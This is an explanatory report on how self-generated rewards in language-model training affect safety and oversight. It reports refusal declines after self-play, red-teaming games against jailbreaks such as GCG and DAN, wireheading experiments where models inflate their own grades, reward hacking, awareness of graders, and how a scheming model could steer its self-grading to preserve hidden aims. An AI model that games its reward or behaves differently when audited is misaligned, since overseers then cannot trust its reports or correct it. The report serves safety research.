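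The same difficulty affects their results for SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer by practising on increasingly difficult tasks that the system generates. After training, it completed unsafe tasks 55.3% of the time, up from 39.5%. But it had also become much more capable. Its success rate on ordinary tasks in a code editor rose from 13.0% to 40.5%, so it would have completed more unsafe tasks even if its judgement had not changed. The transcripts are stronger evidence of a change in judgement, because the original agent refused some harmful instructions that the trained one carried out, such as a request to insert a horrific picture into a normal video to startle viewers.

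### Refusals in instruct models

In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) applied two self-training methods to instruct models, which had already learned to refuse harmful requests. The methods were Absolute Zero and EVOL-RL, which rewards agreement with the majority vote and adds a bonus for novelty. Each run lasted 500 steps. The table shows how often the models refused 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set before and after EVOL-RL.

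| Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.0 | 69.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.7 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.2 | 72.1 |

The Qwen model failed to refuse 5 requests before training and 157 afterward. Most of the decline came early, with refusal rates falling by 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps, and Absolute Zero produced a similar decline. These figures probably overstate the practical danger, because a model that doesn't refuse may still not give a useful answer, particularly if it has only a billion parameters. Even so, refusal can weaken quickly in a model that starts out refusing nearly every request.

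The remedy that Liu and colleagues propose is to hold part of the network still while the rest learns. They use transcoders, auxiliary networks that re-express the activity of a model's layers as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature receives a score for its contribution to refusing a harmful request:

score = (change in the log-probability of refusing per unit of the feature) × (the feature's activation)

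If raising a feature by one unit adds 0.3 to the log-probability of refusing, and its activation is 2, it scores 0.6. The researchers kept the features that scored highly across three collections totalling 1,429 harmful prompts. These made up 1.2% to 1.8% of all features.

Setting the selected features to zero in the Llama model cut its refusal rate from 96.2% to 48.7%, while setting randomly chosen features to zero had no consistent effect. The model still refused nearly half the requests, so other parts of the network must also contribute to refusals.

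During self-training, a penalty limits how far these features' activations drift from their original values on a set of reference prompts. It resembles the usual KL penalty but applies to a small part of the model's internal activity instead of its output. With the penalty, refusal rates stayed above 95% and reasoning improved about as much as without it. Adding a separate safety reward model to the training objective preserved fewer refusals and reduced the reasoning gains.

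A stronger penalty protected safety better but also made the models refuse more harmless requests. At the strength the researchers recommend, they report only that such refusals stayed below 18%. The paper gives that strength as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. The 0.8 setting is more likely to have produced the refusal rates above 95% for harmful requests, because the paper's comparison of settings reached only about 90% at 0.5. The method also needs a model that already behaves well and a list of harmful prompts, so it can preserve only behaviour that someone thought to measure beforehand.

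### Whether the source of the reward is to blame

These declines followed self-training, but the self-generated reward may not have caused them. EVOL-RL takes its labels from the model's own votes, while Absolute Zero takes them from the interpreter. If self-generated labels were the main problem, EVOL-RL should have done clearly more harm, but refusal rates ended at around 70–75% with both methods. The comparison is rough because the two methods also use different tasks.

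Neither method rewarded compliance directly. The training tasks were mathematics and code, so the models had no harmful requests to accept or refuse. The loss of safety must have been a side effect of learning something else, carried over through shared weights. Training with an answer key could have the same side effect, because it too would reward a model only for solving the given problem.

An experiment by Shao and colleagues supports this explanation. They collected the problems that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had solved correctly during self-play, along with its solutions, and fine-tuned the original model on them. They found nothing harmful in this data. The share of safe responses on HarmBench was 70.5% for the original model, 63.5% after self-play and 52.25% after fine-tuning. Imitating correct solutions, with no reward, therefore reduced safe responses by more than twice as much as reinforcement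 learning did. The researchers suggest that the pressure to improve at a task may be a root cause. They cite earlier work by Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model refuse harmful requests less often.

This experiment changed the training algorithm but kept the self-generated problems, so it cannot show whether training on problems written by people would have been safer. Fine-tuning may also have changed the model more, in which case the extra harm would be due to the size of the change.

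Another of their results suggests that a model can become less likely to refuse even when its weights stay fixed. Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of the requests in RedCode-Gen. When the researchers added notes to its prompt about strategies that had worked in its earlier software repairs, it refused only 54.4%. Focusing a model on completing tasks, whether through training or a prompt, may be enough to make it refuse less often.

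Researchers could isolate the effect of the reward's source by training two copies of one instruct model on the same mathematics questions, with the same algorithm and number of updates. One copy would be rewarded for matching an answer key and the other for matching its own majority vote. If refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 78% with the answer key and to 74% with the vote, then 20 of the 24 points lost under the vote would have come from training on mathematics and 4 from the source of the reward. Repeating both runs on questions the model wrote would separate the effect of self-written questions from that of self-generated labels. The researchers should also compare the copies at equal KL divergence from the original model, in case one reward changes the model more per update.

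Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. According to Apollo, arguments about why traits spread have so far been mostly qualitative, and finding the responsible pressure would let developers correct the cause.

### Self-play that makes models safer

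Self-play can also strengthen refusals if it rewards safe behaviour. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; first posted in June 2025) describes Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both an attacker and a defender. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it, disguising the harmful ones and making the harmless ones look suspicious. The defender then answers. Each role reasons privately before it writes, so the defender never sees the attacker's plan.

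A separate safety classifier, such as WildGuard, labels whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused. The table shows the defender's reward from the game if each part of that reward is worth 1 point.

| Request | Defender's response | Harm | Refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refuses | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmful | Gives harmful help | −1 | −1 | −2 |
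| Harmful | Gives a harmless answer without refusing | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Gives a harmless answer | +1 | +1 | 2 |
| Harmless | Refuses | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Refusing a harmless request scores 2 points less than answering it, so the defender cannot maximise its score by refusing everything. The attacker wins by getting the defender either to give harmful help or to refuse a harmless request.

In tests on five Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method cut the success rate of attacks by up to 95% on models that had already received safety training. Training both the attacker and the defender also kept the attacks varied. When the defender stayed fixed, the attacker settled on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, regardless of the request it started from. Training for the game alone can make ordinary conversation worse, so the method optionally includes fine-tuning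 on the model's own responses.

They also prove a safety guarantee for a simplified game with a single reward, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores 0. At a Nash equilibrium, neither role can improve its result by changing its strategy alone. If some prompt led the defender to score below 0, the attacker would choose that prompt, and the defender could then do better by refusing. So at equilibrium every response must score at least 0, which the researchers define as safe. However, the scores come from the reward model, so if it mistakes a dangerous answer for a harmless one, the guarantee counts that answer as safe and training does not discourage the defender from giving it.

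Safety Self-Play, a method developed by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, relies on an outside judge in much the same way. A separate language model reads each answer alongside a written list of prohibited uses and scores it from 1, for a refusal or safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance:

attacker's reward = (score − 1) ÷ 4

defender's reward = (5 − score) ÷ 4

A score of 2 therefore gives the attacker 0.25 and the defender 0.75. The method also stores cases in which either role did badly and replays them later, prioritising the worst failures and those replayed least.

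Training made two attacks on Qwen2.5-7B much less successful. The success rate of GCG, which searches automatically for text that defeats a model's safeguards, fell from 85.2% to 1.7%, and that of DAN, a set of role-playing prompts, fell from 92.4% to 1.3%. Results were a little weaker on Vicuna-7B, where GCG still succeeded 8.8% of the time and an earlier defence did slightly better. All the training goals were harmful, and the reward has no term for answering harmless requests, so it doesn't discourage a model from refusing too often.

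In both methods, the model writes the attacks and an outside judge decides who won. Absolute Zero also uses an outside check, but it made models less safe. The main difference is that its interpreter checks only whether an answer is correct, not whether it is safe. These safety results therefore support training on self-written tasks, but they do not test whether a model could judge its own safety.

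### A model that chooses its own score

Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, removed both the outside judge and the criteria. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, on 2,400 prompts, mostly about the model itself, covering AI risk, the model's persona and welfare, introspection and moral dilemmas. After each answer, Zhong asked the model for a reward from 0 to 9, and GRPO used that number as the answer's reward. The rating itself was rewarded only for being a valid number, so training did not directly favour generous ratings.

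Zhong worded the request for a rating in two ways. In one, Zhong only asked the model to rate its response. In the other, Zhong told the model that it was being trained and could use the chance to shape itself. Zhong did 30 runs of 600 steps with each wording, with 16 answers to each prompt. All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order.

Different training runs produced different behaviours. Before training, the model always identified itself as Qwen3.5, made by Alibaba. Afterwards, some versions identified themselves as Llama-3, and one as the Guardian Angel of China. Other runs produced expressions of bliss, declarations of loyalty to the Party, or strings of hyphenated words. Some versions learned to state that their answer was complete and deserved full marks. This is a simple form of reward hacking, because the model reads that statement just before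 it chooses the score.

GRPO's formula helps explain how small accidents could grow into such differences. In a test before training, the model gave a single number in only 71 of 248 ratings, and 42 of those were 9. Suppose that 15 answers in a group receive a 9 and one receives a 5. The standard formula gives each of the 15 an advantage of +0.26 and the other one −3.87, so training strongly discourages whatever that answer contained. Without criteria to correct the scores, a different accident in another run can change the model's behaviour in a different way.

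The untrained model always denied having feelings, being conscious or suffering. Many of the trained versions claimed feelings or consciousness, and a few claimed to suffer. Many trained versions had also started answering yes to almost any question, so Zhong also reported results without the versions that did this excessively. Even the remaining claims are poor evidence of an inner life, because the training could reward a claim whether or not it was true. Zhong thinks a model of this size probably has no moral status, but adds that nobody understands the question well.

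Zhong describes the work as mostly a toy project and did not test the effect of most design choices. The prompts invited the model to talk about itself, which probably made persona changes more likely than training on mathematics would. A useful control would replace the model's scores with random numbers from 0 to 9. If those runs also produced angels and Party loyalists, the personas would be due more to unguided reinforcement learning than to the model's choice of reward.

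## What remains for overseers to check when the model supplies the reward

An overseer, such as a developer's safety team, an outside auditor or a regulator, could not have predicted which of Zhong's runs would produce a guardian angel, even after reading all of the training code. Zhong's method included no criteria for a good answer. Most self-generated rewards give overseers more to check, though still less than an external reward does.

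### Checks that depend on an external reward

With an external reward, overseers can read the checker's code, or the rubric if a person or a separate model does the grading. They can check the answer key against an expert's solutions to a sample of the questions. They can read the task list and remove anything they don't want the model to practise. If a reward model gives the scores, they can measure how often it disagrees with human graders. None of these checks depends on the model in training, so overseers can do them before training and repeat them later with the same result.

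External rewards have faults too. Programs that extract final answers can misread them, and a reward model is a neural network that nobody can read like code. But a bug in a checker or a mistake in an answer key stays the same throughout training, so overseers can still find it later.

The table shows how these checks change with each kind of self-generated reward.

| Source of the reward | Rule for scoring | Answer key | Task list | Comparison with human graders |
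|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Readable formula, but the scores depend on the current weights | None | Readable in advance | Possible on a sample of answers |
| Agreement | Readable matching program, but the winning answer depends on the current weights | Only pseudo-labels, which can change at every update | Readable in advance | Easy, because the answers are short |
| Self-play | Readable if an interpreter checks the answers; otherwise as for agreement | Computed by the interpreter, or pseudo-labels | Readable only once the model has written it | Possible, and also useful for judging the tasks |
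| Label coherence | Readable score and constraints, but the preferred labels depend on the model | The chosen labels, readable before they train another model | Readable in advance | Possible before training starts |
| The model's own verdicts | Readable prompt and rubric, but their application depends on the current weights | None | Readable in advance, unless the model writes the tasks | Possible, including for any written reasons |

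Methods based on label coherence leave overseers the most to check. Internal Coherence Maximization chooses its labels before any model is trained on them, so overseers can sample and correct them as they would an ordinary answer key.

The formula for a confidence reward can be simple, but reading it doesn't tell an overseer which answers it will favour, because the scores change as the model is trained. Suppose a question has two candidate answers, A and B, and the reward is the average log-probability of an answer's tokens. After 100 updates, A scores −0.2 and B scores −0.3, so training favours A. After 300 updates, mostly on other questions, A scores −0.25 and B scores −0.1, so training favours B, even though the formula is the same.

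### The target moves during training

A self-generated reward may rise because the model's answers have changed or because its standard for judging them has, whereas reward under a fixed answer key rises only when the model matches the key more often.

Logs can help tell these apart. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, the reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped as accuracy collapsed. Developers can record both without any labels, along with entropy and answer length. They could also count how often the same final answer appears across different questions, which would have exposed that model's stock answer. But the count would miss other kinds of collapse, such as when one of Ding's small networks gave a balanced mix of answers while its accuracy fell to chance.

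Logs are inexpensive to store but take time to read. Self-Rewarded Training had produced 307,200 answers by update 600. At one minute per answer, reading them all would take 5,120 hours, so overseers would have to read a sample and rely on summary statistics for the rest.

Overseers can recompute a majority-vote reward from the saved answers, but to recompute a confidence reward they also need the weights that produced each score. A 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving it after each of 600 updates would take 8.4 terabytes. Saving every fiftieth version would reduce this to 168 gigabytes, but overseers could not verify most of the scores exactly.

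Another option is to use a frozen copy of the model as the judge. The standard then doesn't change during training, and overseers can test it beforehand on answers of known quality. For a reward based on log-probability, this may add little computation, because training with a KL penalty already runs a frozen reference model on the same answers. Written verdicts take more computation because the copy has to generate text.

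Because a frozen judge doesn't change, the model can also learn to exploit it, as happened in experiments with Intuitor. Freezing the labels instead avoids this, but any wrong label then keeps rewarding the same error.

### Nobody chose the tasks

In ordinary fine-tuning, developers choose the training data and can add examples of safe behaviour. They lose this control in self-play because the tasks do not exist until the model writes them. Shao and colleagues, who measured the safety of Absolute Zero models, list this loss among the features that make self-evolving systems risky.

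Developers can still restrict the topics, filter the tasks and read samples. If 1% of the questions from one R-Zero iteration were objectionable, a reviewer who read 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If 0.1% were objectionable, the chance would be about 26%. At a minute per question, the reviewer would spend five hours on each iteration.

Reviewing the tasks would not have prevented the decline in safety after Absolute Zero training, because the problems were harmless. Developers who control the task list can therefore keep out material they recognise as bad, but they cannot learn from that control how the remaining tasks will affect the model.

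Behavioural audits address that problem by testing what the model does. Shao and colleagues contrast risks that emerge during self-training with tests of a "static snapshot" of a model, so a single audit before training is not enough. Testing 20 times in one run, as they did, would require about 8,000 responses if each round used all 400 HarmBench requests. A program can generate and grade these responses, but the grader may be wrong. With 400 requests and a safe rate near 64%, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so a small decline could go unnoticed for several rounds.

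Audits cover only the behaviour that somebody decided to test. A standard set of harmful requests would miss the problems that Shao and colleagues also found in agents that changed their tools or memory instead of their weights. Agents built on leading models created and reused tools with potential vulnerabilities in more than 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious outside tools almost 93% of the time. In another example, a customer-service agent learned from past feedback to offer refunds nobody had asked for.

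### Shared errors leave no trace in the reward

Suppose a model answers two questions eight times each. All eight answers to the first are 42, which is correct. All eight answers to the second are 12, but the correct answer is 20. Grading with an answer key gives an average reward of 1 on the first question and 0 on the second, while grading by majority vote gives 1 on both. The model may also be equally confident in its answers to both. The two questions therefore look the same in the reward log, and an overseer has no reason to look at the second.

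The usual proposal is to test the model on a small set of questions with trusted answers that never enter training. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* found that about 170 such problems were enough to locate the peak in accuracy before a collapse. If an expert needs half an hour per problem, labelling that many would take 85 hours, about a hundredth of the time needed to label the whole training set.

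A set that size is enough to detect large failures. If accuracy is near 50%, a score on 170 problems has a standard error of about 4 points, although comparing the same problems before and after training removes some of that noise. Rare errors are harder to catch. If 1% of a model's answers contain a particular mistake, there is an 82% chance that it will appear at least once in the answers to 170 random questions. If the mistake affects one answer in a thousand, the chance is 16%, and raising it to 95% would take about 3,000 labelled questions.

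Developers also need one set of problems for choosing when to stop training and another for reporting the result. If they pick the best of many checkpoints by its score on 170 problems and then report that same score, some of the apparent gain will be luck.

A labelled set cannot cover questions that nobody can answer reliably, though a self-generated reward would be most useful for those questions. A frozen copy does not help with them because it started with the same misconceptions as the model in training. A model from another developer may catch some of these misconceptions, and comparing the two models' answers is easy, but both may have learned the same mistake from similar text. Even the stronger models that checked R-Zero's labels disagreed about how many were correct, so such disagreements are more useful for choosing which answers a person should examine than for deciding which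 model is right.

### A model could steer its own reward

A model that grades itself can increase its reward by improving its answers or by inflating its grades. Researchers call the second strategy wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed levers to stimulate their own brains. More generally, the term means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove a simple result about it. Suppose a model can always obtain the maximum reward of 1 by manipulating the measurement, and honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1. Manipulation is then better by at least

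1 − r

at every step, however much the model values future rewards, because it can manipulate those too. If honest summaries earn 0.2, inflating the grade gains 0.8 each time. The proof assumes that the manipulation is always available, and it does not show that training will find it.

To test that, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on three tasks: single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarising news articles in one sentence. They compared three arrangements. In the first, the reward came from an external measure and the model gave no grade. In the second, the model graded itself, but the reward still came from the external measure. In the third, the model's grade was the reward.

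When Llama's grades of its own summaries served as the reward, the reward reached about 0.95 while measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. With the external reward, both were about 0.20. The gap between the average self-grade and accuracy on summaries was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when training ignored it. On film reviews, which have definite answers, the gap was only about 0.20 with self-graded rewards. Mistral reached 75% accuracy in arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can learn to do a task and to inflate its grades at the same time.

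ROUGE is a crude measure of a summary's accuracy, so 0.05 may understate the quality of the summaries. More importantly, the models didn't need to understand their training to produce these results. Reinforcement learning makes high grades more common simply because they lead to high rewards. The experiment shows that a self-graded reward is easy to manipulate, but not that either model intended to manipulate it.

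A model that understood its training could manipulate its rewards faster and more selectively. For example, it could preserve a particular style or set of values by inflating its grades only on answers that reflected them. Under a majority vote, it could give the same answer every time to questions on a particular topic. Copies of the model could do this without communicating if the same reasoning led each of them to the same choice.

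Africa and Ting recommend separating the model's grade of its own work from its reward. That removes the direct incentive to inflate the grade, but the models still overrated their summaries, probably in part because the external reward gave them no credit for grading accurately. DeepSeekMath-V2 added a reward for accurate grading by comparing the model's self-score with a verifier's. Both remedies bring back an outside measure, so they lose most of what a self-generated reward saves.

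They may also fail with a more capable model. Africa and Ting warn that a model aware of its situation could inflate its grades to influence whether people trust or deploy it, even if the grades never affect its reward.

Using a frozen copy of the model as the judge would stop the model from changing its judge during training, but the copy might share the model's preferences and approve whatever furthers them. *RL Creates Split Personas* quotes an encouraging assessment of one model that had learned to exploit its rewards, which found that the model did not collude with itself when evaluators used it to monitor for reward hacking. But the model had also become much more aware of graders and evaluations. This makes behavioural audits less reliable, because a model that recognises an audit may behave differently outside it.

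### Whether self-generated rewards make scheming more likely

A scheming model pretends to share its developers' goals so that training will not change its own. Unlike a model that only learned to inflate its grades, it treats reward as a means to a goal it can pursue later.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment. The model must have goals that extend beyond the current round of training, understand that training will modify it according to how it behaves, and expect the threat of modification to end eventually, so that it can later act on its goals. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use standard methods to train goal-directed models that are sophisticated enough to scheme. One of his reasons is that many long-term goals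 would give a model a motive to perform well in training, but few goals match what the developers intended.

Confidence and agreement rewards seem less likely than some external rewards to create such goals. They reward a property of one answer, which does not have to change anything in the world. Carlsmith thinks models are more likely to develop goals that extend beyond a training episode when developers train them on long tasks. A model rewarded for agreeing on the answer to a mathematics problem has little use for long-term plans. And if such rewards mostly sharpen a model's existing preferences, as He and colleagues argue, they may add few new aims.

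This argument does not cover every self-generated reward. A self-play agent that repairs software or operates a computer earns its reward through results, even if it chose the task. Many models also go through outcome-based training before anyone applies a confidence or agreement reward, so they could already have aims that those earlier rewards produced.

If a model already has hidden aims, training that amplifies its preferences could make those aims harder to remove. Suppose the aims lead the model to a particular answer to some question in 60% of samples. A majority vote would train it towards giving that answer every time. If the aims led to that answer in only 5% of samples, the vote would train the model away from it. When scheming and honest reasoning reach the same answer, the vote rewards both equally. Under the assumptions of He and colleagues' convergence theorem, solutions that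 reach the majority answer keep their relative frequencies, so if a tenth of them contained scheming before training, a tenth would still contain it afterwards.

An answer key can't detect a schemer either, because a schemer that solves the problem earns full marks, but it at least requires the schemer to solve the problem. With a self-generated reward, the model could earn as much by being consistent or by grading itself generously, so it has more control over what training reinforces. This matters for an objection Carlsmith discusses, that performing well in training might not protect a model's goals because each update could still alter them. A model that grades its own answers could reward those that express its goals, and the updates would then strengthen those goals.

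Hidden influence might also grow without any plan. *Demons Simulators and Gremlins* suggests that repeated reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs could favour internal circuits that promote words which give those circuits more influence later. The post calls this hypothesis "basically unfounded". Zhong's runs produced self-reinforcing habits, but ordinary reward hacking explains them well enough.

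There is no direct evidence either way on whether self-generated rewards create or preserve hidden aims. Studies of these rewards have mostly measured accuracy, confidence and, in a few cases, refusals, none of which would reveal a model that behaved well to avoid being modified. Researchers could train a model to have a known hidden aim, copy it, and continue training each copy on the same questions with a different source of reward: an answer key, a majority vote or the model's own verdicts. They could then test how often each copy acted on the aim when it appeared that nobody was watching. Until someone runs this experiment, the more plausible worry is that self-generated rewards would preserve existing hidden aims rather than create new ones.

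### What the EU AI Act asks developers to document

Under *Annex XI* of the European Union's AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must already document their training methods, key design choices with their "rationale and assumptions", and "what the model is designed to optimise for", in detail appropriate to the model's size and risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, but the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that this annex did not change.

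The phrase could mean the developer's goal or the quantity that training increased. When the reward comes from an answer key, one sentence can describe both because they are close. When it comes from a majority vote, the goal may be correct answers, but training increases agreement with the model's most common answer.

Official guidance does not settle this. The *Model Documentation Form* in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice repeats the phrase and recommends describing the training process in about 400 words. Its worked example is a model that learns to predict text and then trains on human preferences, and it has no example in which the model supplies the reward.

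An informative answer would give both the goal and the calculation. A developer using majority vote could state that it wanted correct answers, that each answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the most common of 32 answers from the current model, and that it assumed agreement would indicate correctness. Since the annex asks for assumptions, the developer should also say how it tested this one. It might report, for example, that rewards matched the true answers on 82% of samples from 200 held-out questions at the start of training and 74% at the end.

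For a reward based on the model's own judgements, the entry would need to include the grading prompt and rubric. It should also say whether the judge changed during training, what human data anchored it, and how often people disagreed with it. Moonshot's public account of Kimi K2 gives some of this information, including the kinds of rubric and preference data used. "Optimised for helpfulness" would be a poor answer, because the rewards came from the model's own judgements of helpfulness, which could change with every update.

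Annex XI also requires information on the origin, selection and number of data points. In self-play, the tasks that a model writes and then trains on appear to count as training data, because the Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's parameters. The form covers the models and methods used to generate synthetic data, which would include the proposer.

The public may never see these answers. Under the *Transparency Chapter* of the GPAI Code of Practice, companies that sign the voluntary code give information on training only on request to the European Commission's AI Office, which must keep it confidential. They must update the information for new versions of a model and keep the old documents for 10 years after the model reaches the market. The documentation measures do not apply to qualifying open-source models unless those models pose systemic risk, and the Act itself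 excludes most research and testing before a model's release. Many of the small experimental models in this field would therefore need no such record.

Developers of models with systemic risk face closer scrutiny. Under the GPAI Code of Practice, they give the AI Office a report that describes the training method and any use of the model to develop, oversee or evaluate models. Grading answers during training seems to count as such a use. If further training materially changes a released model's capabilities or tendencies, the developer must update the report before making the new version available, so self-training after release could trigger another assessment.

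The report must also include a specification of how the model should behave. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that this covers the model's principles and how it should rank conflicting instructions. The specification can't replace an account of the reward, because a developer could publish a careful list of principles while training the model on a grading prompt that omits half of them.

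Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had powers to enforce these duties for the most advanced models. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, but it prefers to begin with technical discussions. The Commission may struggle to examine many training runs in depth. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

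Even a well-staffed office would have trouble reconstructing a reward that changed with the model's weights. Officials with access to the released model could test its behaviour, but to recalculate a confidence score from the middle of training, they would need the version of the model that produced it. Annex XI does not require developers to keep those versions.
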